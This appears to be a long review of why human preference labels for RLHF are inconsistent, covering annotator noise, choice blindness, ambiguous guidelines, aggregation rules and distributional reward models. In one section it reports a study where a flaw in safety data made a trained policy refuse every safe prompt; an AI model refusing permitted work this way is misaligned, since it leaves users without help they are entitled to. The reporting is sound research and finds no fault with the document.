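In PluriHarms, three of the seven prompt pairs asked for essentially the same thing in different words, yet an annotator's two scores for these pairs differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One pair asked how to manipulate a nuclear reactor's boron controls while overriding its safety systems. One annotator scored one version 100 and the other 0. The average scores for the two versions were 79.6 and 64.7, so the wording also shifted the group's average. A pair about reverse-engineering software produced nearly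 as many large individual differences, but they cancelled out, leaving almost equal averages of 48.2 and 49.3.

### Inconsistency and lenient harm ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistent annotators also judge harm differently. They used a new measure for this. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and the researchers kept only the assignments on which all three agreed. For each annotator and theme they calculated

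inconsistency ratio = variance of scores within the theme / expected variance in random groups of the annotator's scores

A ratio well below 1 means the annotator gave similar scores to prompts on the same theme, while one near 1 means the theme made no difference to the spread of scores.

Annotators with below-median ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than those above the median, and the correlation between the ratio and the average score was −0.65. The researchers conclude that inconsistent annotators are systematically more permissive. They also simulated panels of five annotators and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. The 18.6% of harm verdicts that reversed after filtering seem to come from this simulation. An appendix reports that 17 verdicts changed when the panel came only from the more consistent half of annotators and 11 when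 it came only from the less consistent half, but it gives no total, so we can't check these counts against the percentage.

However, the ratio may not measure instability. Suppose one annotator scores every privacy question 85, while another scores mild privacy questions 10 and dangerous ones 90. The second annotator has a much larger spread within the theme and a lower average score, even if they would give every question the same score again. If they treat other themes the same way, their ratio will be close to 1, while someone who judges mainly by topic will have a low ratio. The link with leniency could arise because some people judge by topic and others by severity. The reversed verdicts also don't show that filtering makes the labels more accurate.

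Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone does not explain the inconsistencies in their study, because they persist among annotators who pass attention checks and answer unambiguous items consistently, and they vary with wording and content. If inattention were the cause, clearer tasks and better screening would remove most of the problem. They also found that demographic, political and psychological characteristics barely predicted the inconsistency ratio, which varied more between themes than between people, and that there was no separate cluster of bad annotators.

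Random carelessness should affect both versions of the reactor prompt equally, so it can't easily explain a 15-point difference between the averages. It could easily explain the three scores for the greeting, because someone who passes an attention check can still move a slider carelessly when the item is trivial. The cause matters little for training, since the scores are uninformative either way. It matters more to a project manager, because a break may help an annotator who is distracted but probably won't help one who has no opinion about the greeting.

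The researchers accept that many comparisons with a clear difference in quality probably reflect stable preferences. They also say they have not shown any effect on reward models, and that it "remains an open empirical question" whether filtering or weighting annotators by consistency would improve these models. Both datasets contain scores, so the study can't measure how often the same people would have reversed a choice between two responses.

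They suggest that projects measure annotators' self-consistency by repeating 5% to 8% of items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. In their example, 500 repeats at $0.50 each add $250 to a $5,000 budget. That would give a useful average for the whole project and identify the least consistent annotators, but an estimate for one person based on 20 repeats has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Repeats also can't identify an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative".

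### Annotators who don't notice a swapped choice

Wu used a method from psychology called choice blindness to test how well annotators understood their own choices. In the original experiment, people chose between photographs of faces, and the experimenters secretly handed them the one they had rejected. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many explained in detail why they had chosen the face they had in fact rejected.

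Wu recruited 50 people on Prolific, and each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. After ten of the choices, a new page showed one response labelled "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a written justification. On four of those ten pages, the response shown was the one the participant had rejected. Participants wrote that something was wrong in only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. Thirty-nine of the 50 participants missed all four of their swaps.

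One participant had chosen a response that mentioned Venus in explaining why Lucifer is called the "morning star". The page then showed the rejected response, which described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information". Wu used language models to classify what each justification referred to, then checked the classifications by hand.

| What the justification referred to | Number | Share |
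|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 | 9.0% |
| The response the participant had originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The swapped-in response | 42 | 21.0% |
| Nothing specific to either response | 71 | 35.5% |

Wu takes the result as evidence that preferences depend heavily on how researchers ask for them, but the experiment doesn't establish this about the original choices, which participants made before the swap. In ordinary annotation, the software would already have saved the correct label. Someone can prefer one response for a good reason and forget a moment later which one they chose, especially if the two are similar. Others may notice the swap but say nothing, because they assume the website has made a mistake or don't want to risk their payment.

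The justifications suggest that some participants did remember. More than a third described the response they had originally chosen, even though the other one was on the screen. In all, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, in a justification or the final questionnaire. Wu argues that noticing a swap without reporting it makes no difference because the training data would be equally corrupted, but here the corruption came from the experimenter rather than the annotators' judgement.

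Wu did not show participants the same pairs again, which would have tested whether their choices were stable, but he lists this as future work. If participants often reversed their choices on unswapped pairs, that would be evidence of weak or absent preferences. Repeating the swapped pairs as well would show whether the false feedback changed people's minds, as it did for faces in earlier experiments that Wu cites.

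The result casts doubt on two common forms of quality control. A fluent justification is poor evidence that an annotator had a reason for the choice, since about a fifth of these justifications defended a response they had rejected minutes or seconds earlier. Asking annotators to confirm their recorded choices may also catch few errors. If a software fault reversed the labels and the platform showed each annotator only the response recorded as preferred, most might approve it. Showing both responses again and asking for a new choice would be a better check.

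## Ambiguous guidelines and the design of the question

Even a rested, honest annotator with settled opinions has to interpret the question. To answer "Which response is better?", the annotator needs a rule for deciding, and the guidelines may supply most of that rule or almost none of it. Two annotators who supply the rest differently may label the same pair differently, even though both followed the instructions.

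### What guidelines leave open

Bai and colleagues asked annotators to pick the "more helpful" response in one half of HH-RLHF and the "more harmful" one in the other. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) notes that, for the second half, they gave no explicit guidelines on what counted as harm.

According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT guidelines told annotators to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Annotators could therefore prefer a useful but partly false answer during training and rank it lower during evaluation. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' documents, found no mention of how OpenAI ranked conflicting objectives for GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) links some of the model's undesired behaviour to prompts on which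 annotators' instructions were "underspecified".

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes much more detailed guidelines from OpenAI, which sort requests into those the model should answer, refuse briefly, or decline with empathy. In a simplified version of the rule for brief refusals, a short apology and a statement that the model can't comply earn 7 points. Each flaw, such as judgemental language, lowers the score by a point, and any response with disallowed content gets 1.

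Rules like these leave little discretion over the score, but someone still has to decide what kind of request each prompt makes. When people and an automated system both classified the training prompts, people agreed with only 85% of the system's "safe to answer" classifications.

Guidelines also can't anticipate every case. In one of the team's experiments, some annotators favoured responses to self-harm requests that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that even trained annotators with a structured protocol kept finding pairs they could not confidently judge. Its reward models improved with clearer protocols, but the Skywork team also verified and restructured the data, so we can't tell how much the protocols contributed.

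### A missing instruction that made a model refuse everything

Mu and colleagues traced the effect of one gap in their annotation instructions through to a trained policy. Experienced annotators sampled four responses to each prompt and rated them from 1 to 7. The instructions required diverse responses but didn't specify how often the responses to a safe prompt should include an unnecessary refusal.

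Only a third of the safe prompts had an example of a refusal with a bad rating, so the data contained three times as many refusals with good ratings as with bad ones. The reward model learned to score refusals of safe prompts almost as highly as helpful answers, and the policy refused every safe prompt in the evaluation. The safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data.

The researchers then replaced one of the weaker responses to each safe prompt with a stock refusal and trained again. The new policy no longer refused everything, but in human evaluations it avoided unnecessary refusals on only 84.7% of safe prompts, compared with 98.1% for a policy trained without safety data.

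The problem with the first dataset was which responses the annotators had collected. Every rating could have been correct, so gold questions, repeated items and agreement statistics would not have revealed the problem.

### When principles conflict

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) tried to measure how much a set of written principles leaves to the annotator's judgment. It used 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", from an earlier project. The response pairs came from the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF and from PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset. For each pair and each principle, GPT-4o judged which response followed the principle better, or said that neither did.

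At least two principles favoured opposite responses in 15% to 20% of pairs. In these pairs the annotator's label shows which principle won. The researchers gave each principle c a weight w and fitted the weights to the results:

P(annotator sides with c over c′) = σ(w_c − w_c′)

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with principles in place of responses. In HH-RLHF, rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty had the highest weights, though no principle won all its conflicts. Being helpful, being obedient, and protecting free speech had the lowest weights, as expected when the question is only about harm.

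The ranking of principles changed with the question annotators were asked. PKU-SafeRLHF has separate labels for overall preference, helpfulness and safety. The overall and helpfulness labels ranked about 26% of pairs of principles in opposite orders, and the overall and safety labels did so for 32%.

Reward models trained on the human labels learned to rank principles much as the annotators did. Two models trained on HH-RLHF reversed the annotators' order for 14% and 21% of pairs of principles, whereas an unrelated ranking would reverse about half. A reward model can thus acquire priorities that nobody wrote down.

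Buyl and colleagues also found that when the principles unanimously favoured one response, HH-RLHF's annotators chose the other 28.9% of the time. They call this arbitrary discretion. The annotators were not working from these 21 principles, although *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) suggests that annotators who show arbitrary discretion misread or ignored the text of the principles.

Ordinary error could also explain much of the figure. If annotators' errors are independent, the 63% agreement rate in HH-RLHF implies that they are wrong about 24.5% of the time. GPT-4o's mistakes would add to the apparent rate.

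### One word with several meanings

Ghafouri and colleagues describe how one annotator may read "helpful" as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. Repeated items can't reveal this problem. Specialists in psychological testing call it measurement non-invariance, meaning that the same question measures different things in different people.

Suppose half of a project's annotators read "helpful" as informative and half read it as supportive, and they compare a thorough answer with a kind one. Each annotator follows their own reading 90% of the time. An annotator who sees the pair again makes the same choice 82% of the time, and so appears careful. But two annotators with different readings agree only 18% of the time. The labels split evenly, so the best-fitting reward gap between the two answers is 0, as it would be if everyone had chosen at random.

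Ghafouri and colleagues name three methods that can detect the problem:

- Differential item functioning analysis compares groups of annotators who are similar overall and looks for particular items on which they still differ. Here, the groups would choose alike on most pairs but differ when information competes with warmth.
- Factor analysis across groups examines which ratings rise and fall together. If "helpful" goes with accuracy in one group and with warmth in another, the groups are probably using the word differently.
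- In cognitive interviews, annotators explain how they understood the criteria.

The two statistical methods need annotator identities and several items for each quality, which public preference datasets often lack.

The reason the readings differ also matters. Developers might reasonably train an assistant to treat people differently if annotators disagree about what it should do, but they should fix the question if annotators have only understood a word differently. They could test for this by giving all annotators the same definition and seeing whether the disagreement shrinks.

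Asking annotators about their priorities is only a partial substitute. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that people's stated priorities in PRISM matched the qualities they perceived in responses but, on average, had almost no relation to measures of those qualities calculated from the text. Someone who says they value factual answers may therefore reward answers that seem factual to them.

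### The same responses, rated and compared

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested whether disagreement comes mainly from the items, the annotators or the form of the question. They had 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course judge 720 pairs from HH-RLHF. Two annotators judged each pair in two tasks, at different times. In one, they rated each response from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both responses, chose A, B or no preference, and said how large the difference was. The researchers deliberately left "quality" undefined.

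Many researchers assume that comparisons are more reliable than ratings, but here agreement was about the same.

| Measure | Separate ratings | Direct comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa for scores | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Same verdict (A, B or no preference) | 54% | 59% |
| Weighted kappa for verdicts | 0.38 | 0.40 |

But an annotator's ratings agreed with their own direct comparison only 60% of the time. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people may choose one option in a direct comparison yet rate the other higher.

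Annotators also disagreed on different items in the two tasks. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the two annotators' scores were at least three points apart. The overlap between the ambiguous items in the two tasks was 0.25, on a scale where 1 means identical sets. They concluded that difficulty depends more on task design than on the items.

The study lacked a control needed for that conclusion, because no annotator did the same task twice. If people repeating the comparisons would give the same answers only 60% of the time, the change of format would explain none of the mismatch. Some items also seem harder than others, because the sets overlap more than the roughly 0.11 to 0.15 expected of unrelated sets of this size.

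The researchers varied the annotators by using language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They counted a model as preferring whichever response it could predict more easily as text. Agreement between pairs of models was mostly above a kappa of 0.8, but the items that were ambiguous for models hardly overlapped with those that were ambiguous for people, with an overlap below 0.07. This is weak evidence about today's AI judges, which are far more capable and judge quality directly.

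### Changing the choices but not the reward

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) reports a more controlled test of how the question affects the answer. Participants compared short paths taken by a vehicle in a grid-based game. Each move subtracted a point, a coin added one, and reaching the goal added 50. Everyone learned these values first, so the underlying reward was the same for all.

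People can use the same point values to compare paths in different ways. They can add up the points earned within each path (partial return) or judge how far its moves fall short of the best possible ones (regret). A path that collects a coin while driving away from the goal can rank above another path on partial return but below it on regret.

The researchers tried to push participants towards one rule or the other. Some participants saw the relevant totals on the screen. Others learned to calculate them, studied a worked example and practised with feedback. For a third group, the researchers changed only the question. The neutral wording was "Which path do you prefer?", and the alternatives asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making".

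| Change | People per group | Shift towards points rule | Shift towards regret rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals on the screen | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Yes | No |
| New question wording | 9 | Yes, but small | Not significant |

In a version of the game with random tunnels, the researchers tried another wording, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They wanted people to judge each path by where it left the vehicle as well as by the points earned. The new wording did not significantly move choices towards that rule, but it moved them towards the regret rule, so the effect of a new wording is hard to predict.

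These changes usually helped the algorithm learn a reward function that produced near-optimal play. One exception was training people to use the points rule, which led to worse results in the original game.

None of these tasks involved language. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that most language-model training concerns single responses, where the difference between their rules largely disappears. In the game, they could also check the learned reward against known point values. Chatbot responses have no such values, so wording the question to make labels fit the reward model's assumptions could also move the labels away from what people want.

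Kern and colleagues provide evidence from text, although their annotators labelled single tweets instead of choosing between responses. Annotators marked 51.6% of tweets as offensive when the questions about hate speech and offensive language appeared on one screen, and about 59% when they appeared on separate screens.

The difference carried over into models trained on the labels. For offensive language, the single-screen model's predictions agreed with those of the other four models at an alpha of 0.68 to 0.75, while those four agreed with one another at 0.86 to 0.90. For hate speech, no layout stood out in this way.

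### Ties, scales and the number of options

In Dsouza and Kovatchev's comparisons, annotators chose "no preference" 20% of the time. Many projects don't offer that option. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026), for example, compared interface designs on a four-point scale with no neutral choice. InstructGPT's annotators, by contrast, rated each response from 1 to 7 and then ranked four to nine of them, and their instructions encouraged ties between responses of similar quality.

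Annotators who see no difference between two responses but have to choose one may use a shortcut, as tired annotators might. If 70% of them choose the more confident response because they need some basis for choosing, the best-fitting reward gap is 0.85, the same as if 70% of people actually preferred it.

Bai and colleagues reduced this problem by discarding comparisons with the weakest level of preference, then gave all the others equal weight. Keeping the levels of preference would preserve more information, but only if annotators mean similar things by "much better". A scale with defined points, like the one Mu and colleagues used, can help with this.

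A tie option can also hide the difference between "equally good" and "I can't compare these", which might be the honest answer when an annotator doesn't understand two technical responses. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) treats the two separately. Some of its interfaces let people express indifference, and all of them let people leave a preference incomplete.

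The number of responses in each question can matter too. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) trained reward models on choices between responses by GPT-3.5 and the stronger GPT-4. The reward model correctly scored GPT-4's responses higher when each question offered two responses, but favoured GPT-3.5's when each offered four. GPT-4 simulated the annotators, so the experiment shows how training can go wrong but not how often it does with people.

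The "IIA" in the title stands for independence of irrelevant alternatives, the assumption that adding options doesn't change the relative popularity of the existing ones. Suppose 70% of people prefer detailed answers and 30% prefer brief ones. With one answer of each kind, most people choose the detailed one. With three nearly identical detailed answers and one brief one, each detailed answer gets about 23% of the choices and the brief one gets 30%. A reward model based on this assumption would score the brief answer highest. Asking for a full ranking avoids the problem in this example, because 70% of people would still rank each detailed answer above the brief one.

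### Two annotators and a padlock

Suppose a user says they are locked out of their garden shed and asks how to open the padlock without leaving any sign. Response A explains how, while Response B declines and recommends a locksmith. The guidelines tell annotators to prefer responses that are "helpful and safe", but don't specify which matters more.

One annotator puts helpfulness first and picks A, since most people who ask this probably own the shed. The other puts safety first and picks B, because wanting to leave no sign suggests a burglary. Both have followed the guidelines, and each would choose the same response again next week.

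Each pair gets only one label, so the two annotators never visibly disagree. Suppose that each follows their own rule on 90% of such pairs, and that the first works faster and labels 70% of them. The share of labels favouring the more helpful response is then

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

The best-fitting reward gap is ln(0.66 / 0.34), or about 0.66 in favour of A. The reward model's input doesn't include who labelled each pair, so it can't learn that one annotator prioritises helpfulness and the other safety. Instead, it learns a single rule of favouring the instructions for requests like this. With β at 0.1, the ideal policy would multiply the starting model's odds of giving A over B by about 760.

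If the safety-first annotator had worked faster and labelled 70% of the pairs, the gap would have been the same size in favour of B, and the policy would have learned to decline. The developers' guidelines would have been the same in both cases. If the guidelines had said that safety comes first whenever a request suggests a crime, both annotators would have chosen B about 90% of the time. The gap would then be 2.2 in B's favour whoever worked faster, though people locked out of their own sheds would get less help.

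## Stable disagreement between annotators

Better guidelines could have resolved the padlock case, but they can't determine whether someone prefers a two-line answer to a full explanation. Attentive people differ on such questions, and each would probably give the same answer next week. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* separates this variation from error by the reason behind a label. A label is an error if it results from carelessness, a misread instruction or a faulty interface, and valid variation if it reflects ambiguity in the task or a real difference between people. The distinction is hard to apply because most datasets record only the label, not the reason for it.

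### Why annotators split

*Diverging Preferences* gives the most detailed evidence on preference pairs. Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual annotators' labels for MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. HelpSteer2's annotators had scored each response from 1 to 5, so the researchers treated a one-point difference as a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref's 10,000 pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's 12,000 diverged.

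The researchers developed a list of ten causes of disagreement from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. Three of the researchers then classified 50 new pairs from each dataset and agreed fairly well, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | What annotators disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
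| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Task underspecification | How to read an unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Safety | Whether safety concerns justify a refusal | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether the model can do what the user asks | 4% | 4% |
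| Comply or refuse | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Refuse or refuse | Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken content that some annotators missed or minded less | 14% | 24% |

In one pair, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the responses are 356 and 53 words long. In another, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response describes what the server does, while the other imitates its command line and waits for input.

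Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual taste, not annotator error, causes most disagreement. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they inferred the causes from the text of the responses. When annotators disagree over a long answer and a short one, they might prefer different lengths, or one of them might have misclicked. The researchers also classified only pairs on which annotators disagreed, so their results don't show whether differences in length are less common where annotators agree.

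The rate of disagreement can't settle the matter either. Four annotators who are each right 88% of the time, with independent errors and no ties, would split on 40% of pairs even if every pair had a correct answer.

### From a split to a single score

Suppose 60% of people prefer response A and 40% prefer B. If they all vote and the majority decides, the reward model receives the same label as if everyone had preferred A. Smaller panels exaggerate the split less. If five randomly chosen people vote on each of many similar pairs, the majority picks A for 68% of the pairs, and the best-fitting reward gap is 0.77.

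Training on every individual label keeps the 60–40 split in the data and gives a reward gap of 0.41 between A and B. The reward model still gives each response a single score, whatever caused the split. If the starting model produces A and B equally often, the ideal policy with β at 1 produces A 60% of the time. With β at 0.1, it produces A 98% of the time and B, the minority's answer, only 2%.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models at least become less confident when annotators disagree. They trained Bradley–Terry models, built from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, either on majority labels or on all the individual labels. The table shows the average probability that each model assigned to the response it scored higher, in pairs held back from training.

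| Annotators' verdict | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Mostly called it a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Diverged | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Diverged, with significant preferences both ways | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels was slightly more confident about diverging pairs than about agreed ones. Training on all the labels lowered confidence on both groups but hardly changed the difference between them. AI judges named a winner in 73.8% of diverging pairs and 73.1% of agreed ones on MultiPref. On HelpSteer2, they named a winner somewhat less often in diverging pairs (57.3%) than in agreed ones (64.6%).

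### How the majority's favourite can lose

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but that the reward model doesn't see, such as the annotator's identity. They prove that when labels with different hidden contexts are pooled, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by a voting rule called the Borda count:

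Borda count of A = average, over the other responses B, of P(A preferred to B)

Suppose a prompt has a brief, a medium and a long response. Sixty percent of annotators like brevity and rank the responses brief, medium, long. The other 40% want some detail and rank them medium, long, brief. Each cell below gives the share of annotators who prefer the row's response to the column's.

| | Brief | Medium | Long | Borda count |
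|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Medium | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Long | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Sixty percent of annotators rank the brief response first, so it beats each of the others head to head, but the medium response has the highest Borda count. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these shares scores the medium response 0.31 higher than the brief one and predicts that 58% of people prefer the medium response, when only 40% do. With β at 0.1, the ideal policy would multiply the medium response's probability relative to the brief one's by about 21 compared with before training.

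Nobody ranks the long response first, but without it the brief response would win instead of the medium one. The medium response is a reasonable compromise, since everyone ranks it first or second and 40% rank the brief one last. But a developer who pools the labels adopts this voting rule whether or not they meant to choose a compromise.

The rule also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If those who like brevity claimed to prefer the long response to the medium one, the medium response's Borda count would fall to 40% and the brief one would win.

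The theorem assumes unlimited labels, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give each response any score. Most real prompts come with only one pair of responses, so the result can apply only approximately.

Comparisons also leave out how much each person cares. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises school students on applying to college, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. Suppose including the information makes 80% of users worse off by one unit each and the other 20% better off by ten. The average gain is 1.2 units, but 80% of labels favour leaving the information out, which produces a reward gap of −1.39 for including it.

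The researchers prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone. Pooling recovers it in some cases, such as when people's deviations from the average follow the same distribution for every response and are independent between responses. They also warn that giving more weight to strong feelings could be dangerous, because it favours whoever has the most extreme preferences.

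### Reward models that predict disagreement

The remedy they propose, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of scores. In one version the scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function. If A's mean is 1 point higher, the model predicts that 92% prefer A when both standard deviations are 0.5, but only 64% when both are 2. A wide range marks a response that people are likely to judge differently.

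Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on HH-RLHF by mixing its helpfulness and harmlessness labels without marking which was which. In the bell-curve version of the method, differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone, but only 53% for the mixture. The lower figure for the mixture showed that the method had detected that the labels followed different criteria.

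They then judged each response by the bottom 1% of its range, which penalises any response that scores very low under some of the labels. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful response 25.1% of the time. A distributional model that estimated a probability for each of several possible scores preferred it 13.4% of the time. Its accuracy on helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, two points lower than the ordinary model's.

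Zhang and colleagues adapted the bell-curve version to annotators' graded labels. A difference of less than 0.5 between the two responses' scores counts as a tie, a difference of 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and a larger difference as a significant preference. The model is trained to match the share of annotators who gave each label. It also allows one person's scores for the two responses to be correlated, because someone who likes one response will often like a similar one. For HelpSteer2, the researchers built another model that predicts how many annotators will give each score from 1 to 5, and treats a response as divisive if both 1 and 5 are likely.

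The researchers used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to measure how well each model identified diverging pairs. AUROC is the probability that the model rates a randomly drawn diverging pair as more divisive than a randomly drawn agreed pair. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. For ordinary reward models, the researchers treated a smaller reward gap as a sign of disagreement.

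| Reward model | MultiPref AUROC | MultiPref accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 66.3% | 0.482 | 68.3% |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 0.438 | 64.8% | 0.489 | 67.8% |
| Earlier bell-curve method | 0.549 | 53.3% | 0.573 | 57.4% |
| New bell-curve method | 0.615 | 66.4% | 0.582 | 68.4% |
| Predicted 1–5 scores | – | – | 0.648 | 65.9% |

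The best distributional models improved on ordinary ones by about 0.16, and the new bell-curve method did so without losing accuracy at predicting annotators' choices. However, part of the gain comes from the ordinary models scoring below chance. On MultiPref, their larger gaps tended to go with more disagreement, so treating larger gaps as a sign of disagreement would have worked better. NVIDIA's much larger Nemotron reward model scored 0.400 there, and reversing its predictions would raise that to 0.600, almost as good as the new method.

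An AUROC of 0.65 also means the best model ranks about a third of such comparisons wrongly. The model could help a developer choose pairs for further annotation, but it isn't accurate enough for deciding which labels to discard.

### How the choice of annotators changes the result

If preferences differ between people, the result depends on whom the developer asks. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 participants born in 75 countries to rate responses from 21 language models. The models' rankings changed with the sample. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants alone, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa. Participants wrote their own prompts, so these shifts reflect what they asked about as well as their tastes. Rankings from samples of 100 people were also noisy.

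The researchers also simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that suited the wider population badly, and a group of 100 men tended to choose a worse model for everyone else than a representative group did. In the US sample, a group of 100 white people chose a slightly better model for the population as a whole than a representative group did, but a worse one for non-white people, so a better average can hide a worse result for a minority. Even the most popular model won only 45% of the time when shown with three others, compared with 25% by chance. The models date from 2023, so the rankings themselves are only of historical interest.

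Differences within countries may matter as much as those between them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between responses written to express different values, such as traditional or secular ones, and their preferences varied widely in all five countries. When 21 language models were given the same prompts in English, their responses leaned almost entirely towards secular and self-expressive values, and this range covered only 41% of participants' preferences.

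This similarity between models can hide disagreement before annotation begins. Someone who mentions a bereavement might want a response that draws on their faith. If every candidate response is secular, a religious annotator still has to choose one, and may agree perfectly with a secular annotator. In 60% to 80% of cases, none of four responses sampled from the same model expressed traditional values, or none emphasised economic and physical security.

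The researchers tested the consequences by having an AI judge play an annotator with a particular value. Models trained on the judge's choices between PRISM's original responses barely moved towards that value. When the researchers instead asked one model for four responses that "represent diverse values", fine-tuned models beat the original models in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. They used the same approach to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people, in which 2,582 prompts have at least ten annotators each.

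Differences between demographic groups explain only some of this variation. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender. Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. But people within each group disagreed a lot, with alphas of only 0.33 to 0.44 for toxicity.

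Other studies found no demographic pattern. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten annotators judged what to do in each everyday scenario, and demographic groups favoured particular traits at similar rates. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) attributes disagreement between mental-health experts to their professional frameworks rather than their demographics. A panel balanced by age, gender and ethnicity could therefore still leave out an important point of view.

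### Keeping disagreement or choosing one policy

Those who want to keep disagreement argue that discarding it loses information about what people value. Developers could use a distributional reward model, train separate reward models for different groups, or adapt the reward to each user. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) took the group approach, turning a survey of values into about 500,000 synthetic preference examples for 20 countries. Training on these examples reduced the mismatch with a country's values by up to 27.7% compared with strong baselines. In blind tests, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan judged the resulting responses more representative of their national values. A national profile would still misrepresent many people in countries as internally varied as those in the five-country survey.

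Ali and colleagues provide some evidence that keeping disagreement also improves training. Using every rating lowered their models' toxicity score by 0.242, compared with 0.229 for averaged ratings, 0.158 for majority vote and 0.039 when they kept only items on which everyone agreed. The last figure is hard to interpret because participants disagreed on about 85% of items, which left little data. The outcome was also a single toxicity score from an AI model, so it doesn't show whether the trained models served people with minority views any better.

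Some of the evidence on this side is weaker than it looks. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysians judged whether responses to local questions were acceptable, with three people judging each prompt. For 79% of prompts, at least two of the three responses had majority support, so choosing one winner discarded at least one other that most of the judges had accepted. One example is the question of when Malaysia became independent. The answer could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. But participants accepted 65% of all responses, and random acceptance at that rate would give the same result for about 80% of prompts.

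The opposing view is that a product needs a consistent policy, particularly on refusals. If a chatbot gives dangerous instructions to 40% of users because 40% of annotators approved, it still fails everyone who wants those instructions withheld. Zhang and colleagues note that developers who care about differing views often choose a fixed rule, such as refusing if any users think the model should, or asking for clarification when a prompt is ambiguous. Such a rule can lower a model's score in automated tests. WildBench, for example, is a benchmark scored by an AI judge. For 21 of its 50 most divisive prompts, some responses complied and others refused, and the judge always scored compliance higher.

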